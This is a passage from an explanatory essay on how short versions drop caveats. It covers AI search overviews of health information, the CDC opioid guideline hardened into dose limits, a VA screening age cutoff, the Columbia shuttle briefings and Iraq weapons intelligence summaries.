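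Auditors also can't tell how often the same person would get the same answer. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser profile for every query and searched from the United States, so they couldn't measure the effects of location or search history. Google doesn't publish its exact criteria for showing an Overview. In the study's sample, Overviews appeared for 65% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries. People who ask full questions may know less about the subject and be less likely to notice a missing condition, although Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

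The effects on readers are even harder to observe. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Fewer people therefore reach the pages where they could find a missing caveat, but nobody outside the company can see which readers acted on the short answer.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and the user has no way to report it. Website owners have somewhat more recourse, since Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* describes what to do if an answer misattributes their content.

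In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) and other British health charities asked the government to set safety standards for AI health information and to monitor its effects on patients. Xu and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers direct access to data, because collecting 40 days of answers without it took substantial engineering work. Researchers could trace lost caveats only if that data included the retrieved passages as well as the finished answers.

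## Medical guidelines turned into limits, targets and short versions

Outside researchers can't see what people do after reading an AI answer about their health. Doctors' decisions are easier to study because insurers and hospitals keep data on prescriptions and tests. In two US cases, one about opioid painkillers and one about cancer screening, organizations turned pages of conditional advice into a rule based on a single number.

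### What CDC wrote about high opioid doses

Between 1999 and 2014, more than 165,000 people in the US died of overdoses related to opioid pain medication. In March 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016). It advises family doctors and other primary care clinicians on treating adults whose pain has lasted more than three months or past the normal time for healing.

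Opioids differ in strength, so doctors compare doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME). For example, 60 mg of oxycodone counts as 90 MME. The guideline tells clinicians to "avoid increasing dosage to ≥90 MME/day or carefully justify a decision" to go that high.

That sentence contains two caveats. "Increasing" is a scope condition that limits the advice to patients whose dose is about to rise, and "or carefully justify" is an exception. For patients who already take 90 MME or more, the explanation underneath says clinicians should offer to help them taper (reduce the dose gradually) and plan the taper with those who agree. It adds that people who have taken opioids for years may need to taper very slowly, with pauses. The introduction says that the recommendations are voluntary and that the evidence has "notable limitations".

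Short versions of the sentence differ in how many of its caveats they keep. CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions* keeps both, while CDC's *Checklist for prescribing opioids for chronic pain*, from the same month as the guideline, keeps one. The Texas Department of State Health Services later compared the guideline with its 2022 replacement in *2016 vs 2022 CDC Practice Guidelines*, where the account of the older edition has neither caveat.

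| Version | Wording | Limited to dose increases? | Allows justified exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 guideline | "avoid increasing dosage to ≥90 MME/day or carefully justify" | Yes | Yes |
| CDC's questions and answers | "avoiding or carefully justifying opioid titration to 90 MME or more" | Yes | Yes |
| CDC's checklist | "Avoid ≥ 90 MME /day total", "or carefully justify" | No | Yes |
| Texas DSHS | "a strict upper limit of 90 MME/day" | No | No |

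(Titration means adjusting a dose in steps, here upwards.)

The missing "increasing" matters in the checklist because the line appears under return visits, where the clinician decides whether to continue, taper or stop. A doctor could easily apply it to someone who has taken 120 MME for years. The checklist also has too broad an exception for "cancer". The guideline excludes only active cancer treatment and covers survivors in remission who have chronic pain.

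The Texas comparison kept some caveats and made only the advice on dose "strict". It reports that the 2016 edition excluded cancer, palliative and end-of-life care, and its line on short-term prescriptions keeps the hedges "in most cases" and "often".

### How the advice became a limit

Governments and insurers adopted the guideline quickly. By 2018, most state agencies that run Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, reported that they had implemented it. In 2019, Dowell, Haegerich and Chou objected in *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* that some policies went beyond their recommendations. These policies encouraged hard limits and abrupt dose reductions, and some patients suddenly lost their medication or their doctor. People had cited the sentence on 90 MME to justify ending prescriptions or insurance coverage, although it doesn't suggest stopping treatment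 for patients already above that dose.

The limits also reached people for whom CDC hadn't intended them.

| Patients | What the 2016 guideline provides |
|---|---|
| People in active cancer treatment | They are outside its scope |
| People recovering from surgery | They are not its focus, and it refers readers to an anesthesiologists' guideline |
| People in a sickle cell crisis (severe pain caused by an inherited blood disease) | It refers readers to a separate expert report |
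| People taking opioids as treatment for addiction | It is not intended as guidance on their treatment |
| People already taking 90 MME or more | They should get an offer of a slow taper, which they can refuse |

The guideline excludes active cancer treatment in its first sentence, and CDC's checklist has a version of that exclusion at the top. The notes on sickle cell disease and surgery were easier to miss. They only direct readers to other documents, and the checklist mentions neither.

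The recommendation on acute pain, such as pain from an injury, also lost a hedge. It states that more than seven days of opioids "will rarely be needed", and the guideline gives the evidence for it the lowest of four ratings. According to *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022), the edition that replaced the guideline, about half of all states have since passed laws that limit first prescriptions for acute pain to seven days or less. Many insurers and pharmacies set similar limits. These limits turned a prediction about what most patients need into a cap, though individual laws may contain exceptions.

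Professional bodies describe the same pattern. O'Reilly, in *How the CDC’s opioid prescribing guidance went astray*, quotes Patrice Harris, then president-elect of the American Medical Association, as saying that others had "wrongly treated" the recommendations as "hard-and-fast rules". These accounts rest on a consensus panel and on reports from clinicians. They show that people misapplied the recommendations, but not how many policies dropped a given condition or how many patients lost treatment as a result.

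### What happened to patients whose doses fell

Tapering became more common over roughly the same period. Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues (2019), in *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*, studied 100,031 US patients. The share who tapered in a given year rose from 10.5% in 2008 to 22.4% in 2017, but these figures don't show how much of the rise followed the guideline. In about a fifth of tapers, the fastest dose reduction exceeded 10% a week. Dowell, Haegerich and Chou suggest 10% a month as an example for patients who have taken high doses for years.

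*Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) gives the most careful estimate of harm. It used insurance data from 2010 to 2018 to imitate a randomized trial. The 199,836 people included had taken a steady dose of at least 50 MME for six months, and none had cancer, was in hospice care or showed signs of opioid misuse. The study compared people whose dose fell by at least 15% for two months in a row with people whose dose stayed level. The outcome was an overdose, a suicide attempt or an episode of suicidal thinking over about ten months.

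| Daily dose at the start | Risk with a stable dose | Risk with tapering | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–89 MME | 0.69% | 0.62% | 0.89 (0.79–1.14) |
| 90–199 MME | 1.02% | 1.23% | 1.20 (1.02–1.40) |
| 200 MME or more | 1.25% | 1.64% | 1.31 (1.12–1.52) |
| All patients | 0.96% | 1.10% | 1.15 (1.04–1.27) |

Across all patients, the difference was roughly one additional event for every 670 tapers. It was larger at higher starting doses, so tapering looked riskiest for the patients whom a 90 MME limit would affect.

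The results for abrupt stops are less clear. The risk was 1.28%, higher than with tapering, but only 1.8% of treatment episodes ended this way. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.97 to 1.79, which allows for anything from no harm to a large increase in risk. A headline reporting "no significant difference" for abrupt stops would be accurate but could give false reassurance.

Larochelle and colleagues also split the data by period, and found that tapering raised the risk by 22% in 2010–2015 and by 10% in 2016–2018. The two estimates are too imprecise to show a real decline, but they give no evidence that each taper became more harmful after the guideline. The guideline could still have increased total harm by making tapers more common.

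*Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger increases. Among 19,377 patients, the rate of overdose or withdrawal one to two years after a taper began was 1.57 times the rate before it, and the rate of mental health crises was 1.52 times as high. The taper may not explain all of this difference, since a before-and-after comparison can't rule out unrelated changes in patients' lives or illnesses.

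Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in California. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* followed 12,866 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system who had recently started long-term treatment at 50 MME or more. Of the 7,372 who began to taper within three months, 33 had an overdose in the following year, compared with 42 of the 5,494 who didn't. After adjustment, tapering was associated with about half the risk of overdose (hazard ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). The study didn't count suicide attempts or mental health crises.

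Zhou and colleagues think their result differs because the patients were new to high doses and because Kaiser had a program to support safe dose reduction. If they are right, the evidence fits the guideline's original wording better than it fits the hard limits. Keeping new patients off high doses, or bringing them down early, may prevent overdoses, while lowering a dose that someone has taken for years may cause harm. A flat limit of 90 MME loses the distinction between these situations that the guideline made with the word "increasing".

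This reading is tentative because nearly all the evidence is observational. Doctors may taper patients who are already getting worse, and insurance records don't show whether a patient agreed to the taper. Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, in *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, found 15 observational studies with 826,726 participants and judged that only ten had adjusted their analyses appropriately.

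### Taking the number out of the recommendation

CDC's 2022 edition acknowledges that misapplication of the earlier edition contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal symptoms, overdoses and suicidal behavior. It adds sickle cell disease to the formal exclusions and separates advice on starting opioids from advice for people who already take them. A box lists uses of the guideline that CDC did not intend, including as a basis for "rapid tapering or abrupt discontinuation".

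The larger change is that CDC moved most doses and durations out of the short recommendation statements and into notes below them. The statement on dose now advises against going above levels at which further increases are likely to bring diminishing benefits relative to risks. CDC says it wanted to stop people from using the thresholds as inflexible standards. Readers who copy only the statement no longer get a number to enforce. To find the number, they have to open the notes, which also contain its qualifications.

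The change has a drawback, because vague advice is harder to follow. CDC received about 5,500 public comments on the draft. Some commenters feared that less specific recommendations would leave clinicians without practical help, while others feared that specific ones would become rigid laws.

Summarizers can also restore numbers that a revision removed. The Texas comparison reports that the 2022 edition "removes strict limits", but in the same cell it lists 50 MME as a point for caution and 90 MME as one for extra precaution. Those terms are much softer than "strict upper limit", so the revision may have changed how people describe the thresholds, even though it didn't eliminate them.

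### Whether the number or the policymakers did the damage

Some critics blame the original number more than the loss of its caveats. Healio's *CDC's 2022 pain management guidelines are better* (2023) quotes one, Bailey, who called the dose ceiling arbitrary and said it was based on something close to expert opinion. He recalled "a lot of suicides" among patients whose doses fell from 400 to 90 MME, though he gave no figures.

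The guideline's own evidence for 90 MME was weak. CDC's experts agreed that they couldn't identify a single safe threshold. Compared with doses below 20 MME, the risk of overdose was 1.9 to 4.6 times as high at 50 to 100 MME and 2.0 to 8.9 times as high above 100 MME. These two risk ranges overlap heavily. Among veterans with chronic pain who died of an opioid overdose, the median prescribed dose was 60 MME, so at least half were prescribed well below 90.

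CDC nevertheless put the recommendation in category A, meaning that most patients in the group should receive the recommended care. It rated the evidence as type 3, meaning that the true effect might differ substantially from the estimate. Its grading system allows this combination when the benefits of an action greatly outweigh its harms. But an official who read the whole document could reasonably have taken category A as permission for a firm rule. Rich (2020) reports in *Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* that the American Academy of Family Physicians had raised the same concern about strong recommendations based on limited evidence and did not fully endorse the guideline. Rich also thinks the guideline didn't completely address patients who had taken opioids for years, so part of the problem may have been a gap in the original.

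A badly chosen number can explain why limits settled at 90 MME, but some of the problems arose because policymakers left out the guideline's conditions. The guideline excludes active cancer treatment at any dose and recommends slow tapers regardless of the threshold. If policymakers had copied those conditions along with the number, the limits would have affected fewer people and brought doses down more gently.

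Policymakers may have left the conditions out on purpose. They wanted fewer opioid prescriptions, and an insurer can enforce a fixed limit more easily than one that depends on a doctor's justification. Guidelines from before 2016 also had dose thresholds, between 90 and 200 MME, and Washington State already required a specialist's agreement before a long-term dose went above 120 MME. Lack of space is an unlikely explanation, since CDC's questions and answers included both caveats in one sentence.

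We therefore know that the policies lacked the conditions and that some patients came to harm under them, but we don't know whether shortening the text removed the conditions. To find out, researchers would need drafts and correspondence from the agencies and insurers that set the limits.

The blunt version may also have done some good. Opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012, and it fell faster after the guideline appeared, including at high doses. The number of Americans with a prescription opioid use disorder fell from 2.0 million in 2015 to 1.4 million in 2019. Nobody can tell from these trends how much a more qualified policy would have achieved.

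### An age limit in place of a judgment

The evidence is clearer for colorectal screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommended routine screening for bowel cancer from age 50 to 75. From 76 to 85, it encouraged doctors to decide case by case. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health system for nearly nine million US military veterans, turned this advice into a quality measure, a score based on the percentage of eligible patients who were screened. The measure included patients aged 50 to 75 but no one older.

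Age is a poor guide to who benefits from screening. A 74-year-old man in excellent health can expect to live almost 15 more years, while one in poor health can expect fewer than five. Patients need to live about ten more years to benefit, and the American College of Physicians advises against screening people who are unlikely to live that long. Screening can injure the bowel or cause heart complications, so a very ill patient risks harm with little chance of benefit.

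Louise Walter and colleagues at the San Francisco VA described the problem in 2004. Auditors had told the hospital that its screening rate of 58% fell short of the national target of 65%. According to UCSF, her university, Walter's group examined the records of the 229 patients in the audit. Many were elderly and severely ill, some with advanced prostate cancer or kidney failure. The measure counted a doctor's decision not to screen them, or any patient's refusal of the test, as poor care.

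A rate of 58% means that about 133 of the 229 patients had been screened. If the auditors had excluded just 25 unscreened patients for whom the test was inappropriate, the rate would have been 133 out of 204, or 65%, and the hospital would have met its target without screening anyone else.

Walter's audit covered one hospital and couldn't show how the measure affected doctors' decisions. Saini, Vijan and colleagues studied the whole VA system in *Role of quality measurement in inappropriate use of screening for colorectal cancer* (2014). They identified 399,067 patients who were due for another screening test in 2010 and checked whether each had one within two years. They graded patients' health with a standard score based on 17 conditions, such as heart failure and diabetes.

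According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the results, screening rates were about 45% from age 50 through 75 and about 16% from 76 onwards. Among patients aged 70 to 75 in poor health, 40% were tested, compared with 16.5% of those over 75 in good health. An unhealthy 75-year-old was 1.64 times as likely to be screened as a healthy 76-year-old (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 1.97).

The rule therefore coincided with sick patients below the cutoff having tests that were unlikely to help them, and healthy patients above it missing tests that might have. The 16.5% figure probably overstates the missed benefit, because the group over 75 includes people over 85, whom the guideline's advice on individual decisions didn't cover. The comparison of 75- and 76-year-olds avoids this problem.

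### Why a birthday is better evidence than a case history

On average, 75- and 76-year-old patients have almost the same health, income and education, and similar access to doctors outside the VA. If any of these factors determined who got screened, the screening rate would decline gradually with age. Instead, it fell by about two-thirds at the 76th birthday, even after Saini and colleagues adjusted for health and number of doctor visits. Something that changes at that birthday must have caused the drop.

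The opioid guideline reached the whole country at once, while prescribing was already falling and alarm about overdoses was growing. Researchers can't compare otherwise identical patients whom it did and didn't affect, so they have to infer its influence from the order of events and the reasons people gave.

At 76, patients leave both the quality measure and the age range for which the Task Force recommended routine screening, which makes the screening data harder to interpret. Doctors who had never heard of the measure could have stopped screening at 76 because they remembered the guideline's main age range. The sudden drop shows that the cutoff mattered, but not whether doctors got it from the measure or the guideline.

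Doctors who followed the complete advice would have continued to screen many healthy 76-year-olds and few sick ones. But screening dropped whatever the patient's health, which is slight evidence that individual judgment played little part. The quality measure may also have contributed to the drop. VA hospitals used computer reminders tied to quality measures, many told doctors their scores, and some performance pay depended on the results, though it was only a small share of a doctor's income.

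Of the measure's two omissions, only one is a caveat lost from the Task Force's guideline. Both that guideline and the VA's own guidance encouraged individual decisions about screening at ages 76 to 85, and the measure left these out. The measure also lacked an exception for people in poor health, but Saini and colleagues describe the Task Force's advice as routine screening up to 75 with no such exception. The VA could have found one in the American College of Physicians' guideline, but it didn't remove one from the advice it was using.

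Shortly before the study appeared, the VA changed the measure to allow exceptions for patients aged 75 or under with serious illness or a short life expectancy. The guideline's age range stayed the same, so if the measure was responsible, screening of very ill patients in their early seventies should have fallen after the change. Saini and colleagues published too early to check whether it did.

Saini and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kerr and colleagues that VA facilities with high scores on diabetes targets were also more likely to overtreat patients' blood pressure and cholesterol. In rate-distortion terms, such a target assigns the same penalty for every untreated patient, whether treatment would have helped or harmed them.

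### Short versions that show how firm the advice is

Short versions can be worth these risks because people use them. The VA's measure achieved its main purpose: an earlier review of medical records found that about 80% of patients aged 50 to 75 were up to date on screening. Patients inside the measure's age range were also almost three times as likely to have a test as those just outside it. Much of this testing was probably beneficial, because screening had traditionally been underused. Guideline writers have to work out how to make a text short enough to use without removing its limits.

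Summaries should keep the strength of each recommendation. Many guideline groups use GRADE, which labels recommendations strong or weak. A strong recommendation applies to nearly all the patients it covers. Before following a weak one, the clinician should consider the patient's values and circumstances, so the label works as a caveat on the whole sentence.

*Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals* (Santesso, Beauchemin and colleagues, 2023) tested summaries on 33 people who treat children with cancer. Participants thought aloud as they interpreted each part of a summary, and chose the action they believed it called for. The researchers revised the design after each round of about five interviews.

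Some people took a "weak" recommendation to mean "a failure" or "no better than a random recommendation" and said they would be less likely to follow it. Over the first six rounds, 24 of 28 interpretations of strong recommendations were correct, compared with 15 of 28 for weak ones. Neither adding a definition nor using a faded symbol helped. In the seventh round, the researchers replaced "weak" with "conditional" and rewrote the definitions, and all five participants understood.

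Five people are too few to be sure that changing "weak" to "conditional" improved understanding. All five participants in the fourth round had understood the old wording, but only three of the next ten did. The researchers had also planned to stop once at least four of the five people in a round understood, so the final round was bound to look successful. It is still plausible that the new word helped, because "conditional" implies that something else has to be true, while "weak" sounds like a criticism.

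The final design puts the strength of the recommendation in the title and defines it in a box. The reasons appear on the left and the evidence on the right, with a rating for each piece of evidence. This makes more of the caveats visible, but some participants couldn't understand how a strong recommendation could rest on evidence of only moderate quality. CDC's advice on 90 MME, which labels the recommendation category A and its evidence type 3, would presumably have confused them more.

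In *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, Murray, Magendran and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people who write guidelines or review the evidence for them what they wanted from a summary. Most preferred a single page with clear key messages. They wanted it to state how certain the evidence was, without much detail on methods or statistics. The researchers sorted the comments using 94 recommendations from an earlier review of summary formats, but had to add a category for comments on how to describe caveats.

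The workshops showed which format people preferred, but didn't test whether anyone made better decisions with it. A summary that readers rate highly can still omit an exception, as with language models' summaries of clinical text. Santesso and colleagues did test understanding, but not whether clinicians then treated patients differently.

Both groups of participants wanted short texts and additional detail, so both sets of researchers turned to hyperlinks as a compromise. One workshop participant preferred links over footnotes because "it's optional whether you go to it or not". Links suit details that only some readers need, such as drug brand names or statistical methods, but they are a poor place for an exception that reverses the advice, because readers may skip them.

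## Official inquiries and studies of security advice

Official inquiries can often obtain the kind of drafts and correspondence that researchers lack for the opioid policies. Three inquiries that reported in 2003 and 2004 each compared a fuller text with the short version that others relied on. One investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and the other two examined intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

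### The last line of a slide

On 16 January 2003, about 81 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. The shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what engineers learned about the strike during the flight and how much of it reached their managers.

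The engineers used a model called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. Tests had checked the model only for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers thought the foam might measure 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much. (The board's later estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times.)

The Crater model predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because the model did not account for the tiles' stronger lower layer and had overestimated damage in the tests. But those tests used tiny pieces of debris, so they gave little reason to expect the model to overestimate damage from a large piece.

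One slide in the engineers' presentation was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A conservative model is one that predicts more damage than will occur. The warning was in the last line: "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". The ramp is the part of the insulation that the foam came from. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose critique the board printed, suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

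The slide put the reassurance in its title and the reason to doubt it in the smallest subdivision of the text. A count of surviving caveats would not reveal this fault, because the slide did include the warning about test data.

### What the managers heard

At 7:00 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers gave a 40-minute briefing to Don McCormack, who managed the flight's engineering support room. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that it was far larger than anything in the test data. At 8:00, McCormack summarized their findings for the Mission Management Team, which Linda Ham chaired. He didn't show the slides, and the discussion took about three minutes.

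The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed a transcript of the second meeting, which makes it possible to follow the conclusion and its limits separately.

| Stage | Conclusion | Limits that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing | The analysis doesn't show a danger to the flight | Unknown point of impact, debris far larger than in the tests, one case unfinished |
| McCormack's summary | No sign that heat would burn through | "A lot of uncertainty" about size, location and angle, one case unfinished |
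| Ham's restatement | "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission" | None |
| Support room's log | "appears to be no safety of flight issue" | "Appears" |
| Official minutes | No mention of the strike | None |

McCormack accurately reported the engineers' conclusion and several of its limits, but he left out the most useful one, that they had applied their model far outside its tested range. The phrase "a lot of uncertainty" is too general to give a listener much to ask about. The size comparison might have prompted Ham to ask why anyone trusted the model.

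Even the caveats McCormack kept had little effect. He told the meeting that the analysis wasn't complete, but two days later Rodney Rocha, the chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, wrote that Ham had probably come away thinking it was. McCormack corrected that impression on 27 January, after the remaining case had also produced a reassuring result.

The minutes omitted the conclusion as well as the caveats, so they didn't drop the caveats selectively. Another engineer, Robert Daugherty, simulated landings with two flat tires, one possible consequence of the strike. No one shortened his results, but he sent the favorable ones to a wide group of colleagues and shared the worst ones only with his managers and a few engineers.

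### Slides or management culture

The board criticized NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* bases its case against slides partly on the findings of two review boards, which examined hundreds of NASA presentations and reached the same view. Other specialists disagree. Atkinson's *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint* quotes the designer Don Norman, who argues that the engineers buried the warning because they thought it unimportant. In Norman's view, the fault was their mistaken analysis, which the slide reflected.

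Norman is right that the layout can't explain why the engineers discounted Crater's prediction. But the engineers stressed the size of the debris aloud, so they evidently thought it mattered more than its place on the slide suggests. The layout also can't have directly misled managers at their meeting, because nobody showed the slides there, although people did circulate them by e-mail.

A better slide about the tile tests might have made little difference, because the fatal hole was in the leading edge of the shuttle's wing, which has panels of a different material. The engineers assessed those panels with a similar model based on ice tests. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had an angle of 21 degrees. They judged that foam would do less damage than ice because it is less dense, and the briefing dealt mainly with tiles.

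Managers had also formed their opinion before they saw any analysis. On 17 January, before the engineers started work, senior managers said the strike posed no safety issue. On 23 January, the day before the briefing, a flight director told the crew by e-mail that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Engineers had asked for images of the wing, but managers declined to request them. The engineers considered including a slide that argued for images, then dropped the idea. Including it might have been more useful than any change to the slide Tufte criticized.

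*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes a broader explanation by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Foam had hit earlier shuttles without causing a disaster, and NASA gradually came to treat such strikes as normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance" and thinks poor communication between layers of management made it worse. The board gives the example of a foam strike on a booster rocket two flights before Columbia's. Managers repeated earlier reassurances at the next flight's readiness review, and at Columbia's they didn't discuss the strike at all.

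The board said that information is abbreviated, or "rolled-up", as it moves up a hierarchy. But passing every warning upwards would also be a problem, because NASA already tracked 5,396 individual hazards and had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 most serious. The board considered this system extremely difficult to manage. It thought the engineers should have given managers a numerical range of uncertainty, which takes little more space than a vague hedge.

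### Two versions of the estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Three days later, they released a public white paper with a very similar list of key judgments. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a July 2004 report, after the invasion. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reproduces several of the changes.

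| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq "probably" has at least 100 metric tons | Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" | The evidence limit went, the hedge stayed |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the four agents | A judgment became a fact, but the list gained a hedge |
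| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | A judgment became a fact |
| Iraqi secrecy | "we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" | A limit on the evidence became an accusation |

The public paper also left out details of dissent. The estimate described a drone as "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", but the US Air Force's intelligence director disagreed in a footnote, and the Air Force had the main responsibility for analyzing such aircraft. The public paper omitted the footnote, although it implied some disagreement by attributing the claim to "most analysts".

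The public paper said that most specialists thought the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. It didn't say that the doubters included the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts. The four agencies that analyzed intelligence from all sources were split two to two.

The public paper added the phrase "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to the estimate's description of how Iraq could deliver biological weapons. Elsewhere, the estimate had said that Iraq would attempt such attacks if it feared that the regime's survival was at stake, or possibly for revenge. The public paper included the threat without that condition. According to a committee aide, neither the director of central intelligence nor the official who oversaw the estimate could explain who had added the phrase.

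### Compression, style, secrecy or advocacy

Lack of space is a poor explanation for these changes. Deleting "we judge that" saves only three words, and adding the phrase about the homeland made its sentence longer.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". This slightly overstates the pattern, because the public paper became less definite about which chemical agents Iraq was producing. The other changes in the table made the case look firmer or Iraq look more threatening, as one would expect if the drafters were trying to persuade.

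The timing is also consistent with advocacy. National Security Council officials asked for a public paper in May 2002, months before Congress asked for the estimate. Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* cites a July draft written before the estimate it supposedly summarized. Officials produced the public paper by combining a paper already in progress with key judgments from the classified text, rather than simply shortening the estimate.

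None of this proves that anyone deliberately removed the caveats to make a case for war. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons, although that finding doesn't explain the edits to the public paper. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the estimate's shift from earlier assessments "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

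Intelligence officials gave the committee two other explanations, the first of which was style. The official in charge of the public paper had asked its drafter in May to avoid "we", because the paper might appear without naming an agency as its author. The request came long before the estimate, so it probably wasn't an attempt to weaken the estimate's caveats. But avoiding "we" didn't require removing the uncertainty. A similar public paper from 1998 used "we" only once and still included phrases such as "Iraq probably", and the 2002 paper itself used "most analysts assess" in some places.

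Officials' second explanation was that they kept disagreements between agencies out of public documents because Iraq might learn which cover stories were believable. That could explain why they didn't name the Department of Energy. But leaving out the name is less convincing as a way to protect the information, because the public paper still revealed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons.

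Ordinary summarizing may also have contributed, because the classified estimate had already dropped some caveats from its key judgments. These stated that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and two CIA analysts told the committee they would have preferred to label that sentence as an assessment. A State Department analyst said more time would have helped the key judgments reflect the full text, which mattered because many readers read only the judgments. The agencies completed the estimate in three weeks, when such work normally takes months, but most of the analysts thought more time wouldn't have changed their fundamental conclusions.

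Those conclusions were a larger problem than the missing caveats. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the estimate's main judgments overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The committee also said the agencies hadn't adequately explained their uncertainties to policymakers, even though the estimate contained many qualifiers. Keeping every caveat would have made the public paper a more faithful summary, but the assessment it summarized would still have been wrong.

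### The British dossier

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, compared the dossier with classified assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). In a passage quoted by Disarmament Diplomacy, the review called it "a serious weakness" that the dossier didn't make the JIC's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough. Readers may have thought the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was. The review also concluded that the dossier's judgments went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them.

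Salon (2004) compares some of the classified wording with the dossier. One assessment from the weeks before publication said that "we have little intelligence" on how Iraq planned to use chemical and biological weapons. The dossier left this out and said instead that the nature of the regime "makes Iraq a difficult target for the intelligence services". Like McCormack's summary of the foam strike, it kept a general caveat but omitted a more informative one.

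The dossier also claimed that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. PBS (2004) reports that the Butler Review found the claim unclear and said it shouldn't have appeared in that form. The review also said that the prime minister, Tony Blair, might have reinforced the false impression by describing the intelligence to Parliament as "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

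The review attributes the loss of caveats to both shortening and a change of purpose. The JIC had written some of its assessments for military and other planners, who needed to prepare for weapons that Iraq might have. The dossier's drafters then shortened these precautionary judgments, combined points and dropped caveats. For a planner, preparing for weapons that don't exist does much less harm than failing to prepare for weapons that do. The consequences of error are different for people deciding whether to support a war, so they needed more information about the weakness of the evidence, but the dossier contained less of it than the assessments did.

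According to RFE/RL, the review found that ministers wanted the dossier to support tougher action against Iraq, though not necessarily war. Blair replied that nobody had lied or made up intelligence. According to a British Academy article, Lord Hutton thought in his earlier inquiry that suggestions from Blair's staff might have "subconsciously influenced" John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman. If Hutton was right, advocacy can change a text even when its author doesn't intend to mislead.

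Scarlett later told another investigation, the Iraq Inquiry, that the JIC had lacked detailed knowledge but had high confidence in its basic judgments. The dossier may have accurately conveyed what the JIC believed while hiding how little evidence it had. A confident writer has no reason to add "probably", but readers still need to know how limited the evidence is.

Here too, some caveats were lost before anyone wrote for the public. *Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by a committee of British parliamentarians, found that the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment of 9 September 2002 was balanced, but that its key judgments didn't highlight the gaps in what Britain knew. The government's public dossier did keep one important condition. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, it made clear that Iraq couldn't produce a nuclear weapon while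 sanctions remained effective.

After the Butler Review, the JIC began to set out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence in a box on the front page of each assessment. A reader who looks only at the key judgments now sees their limits as well. But a later summary will still omit those limits if its writer copies the judgments without the box.

### Why inquiries give no rate of loss

Governments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so their cases are unsuitable for estimating how often summaries lose caveats. If 80% of briefings omitted an important warning but the omissions never affected the outcome, investigators would still find a missing warning in about 80% of the failures they studied, and each could look like a cause. They would also need to examine ordinary briefings, including those that led to good decisions.

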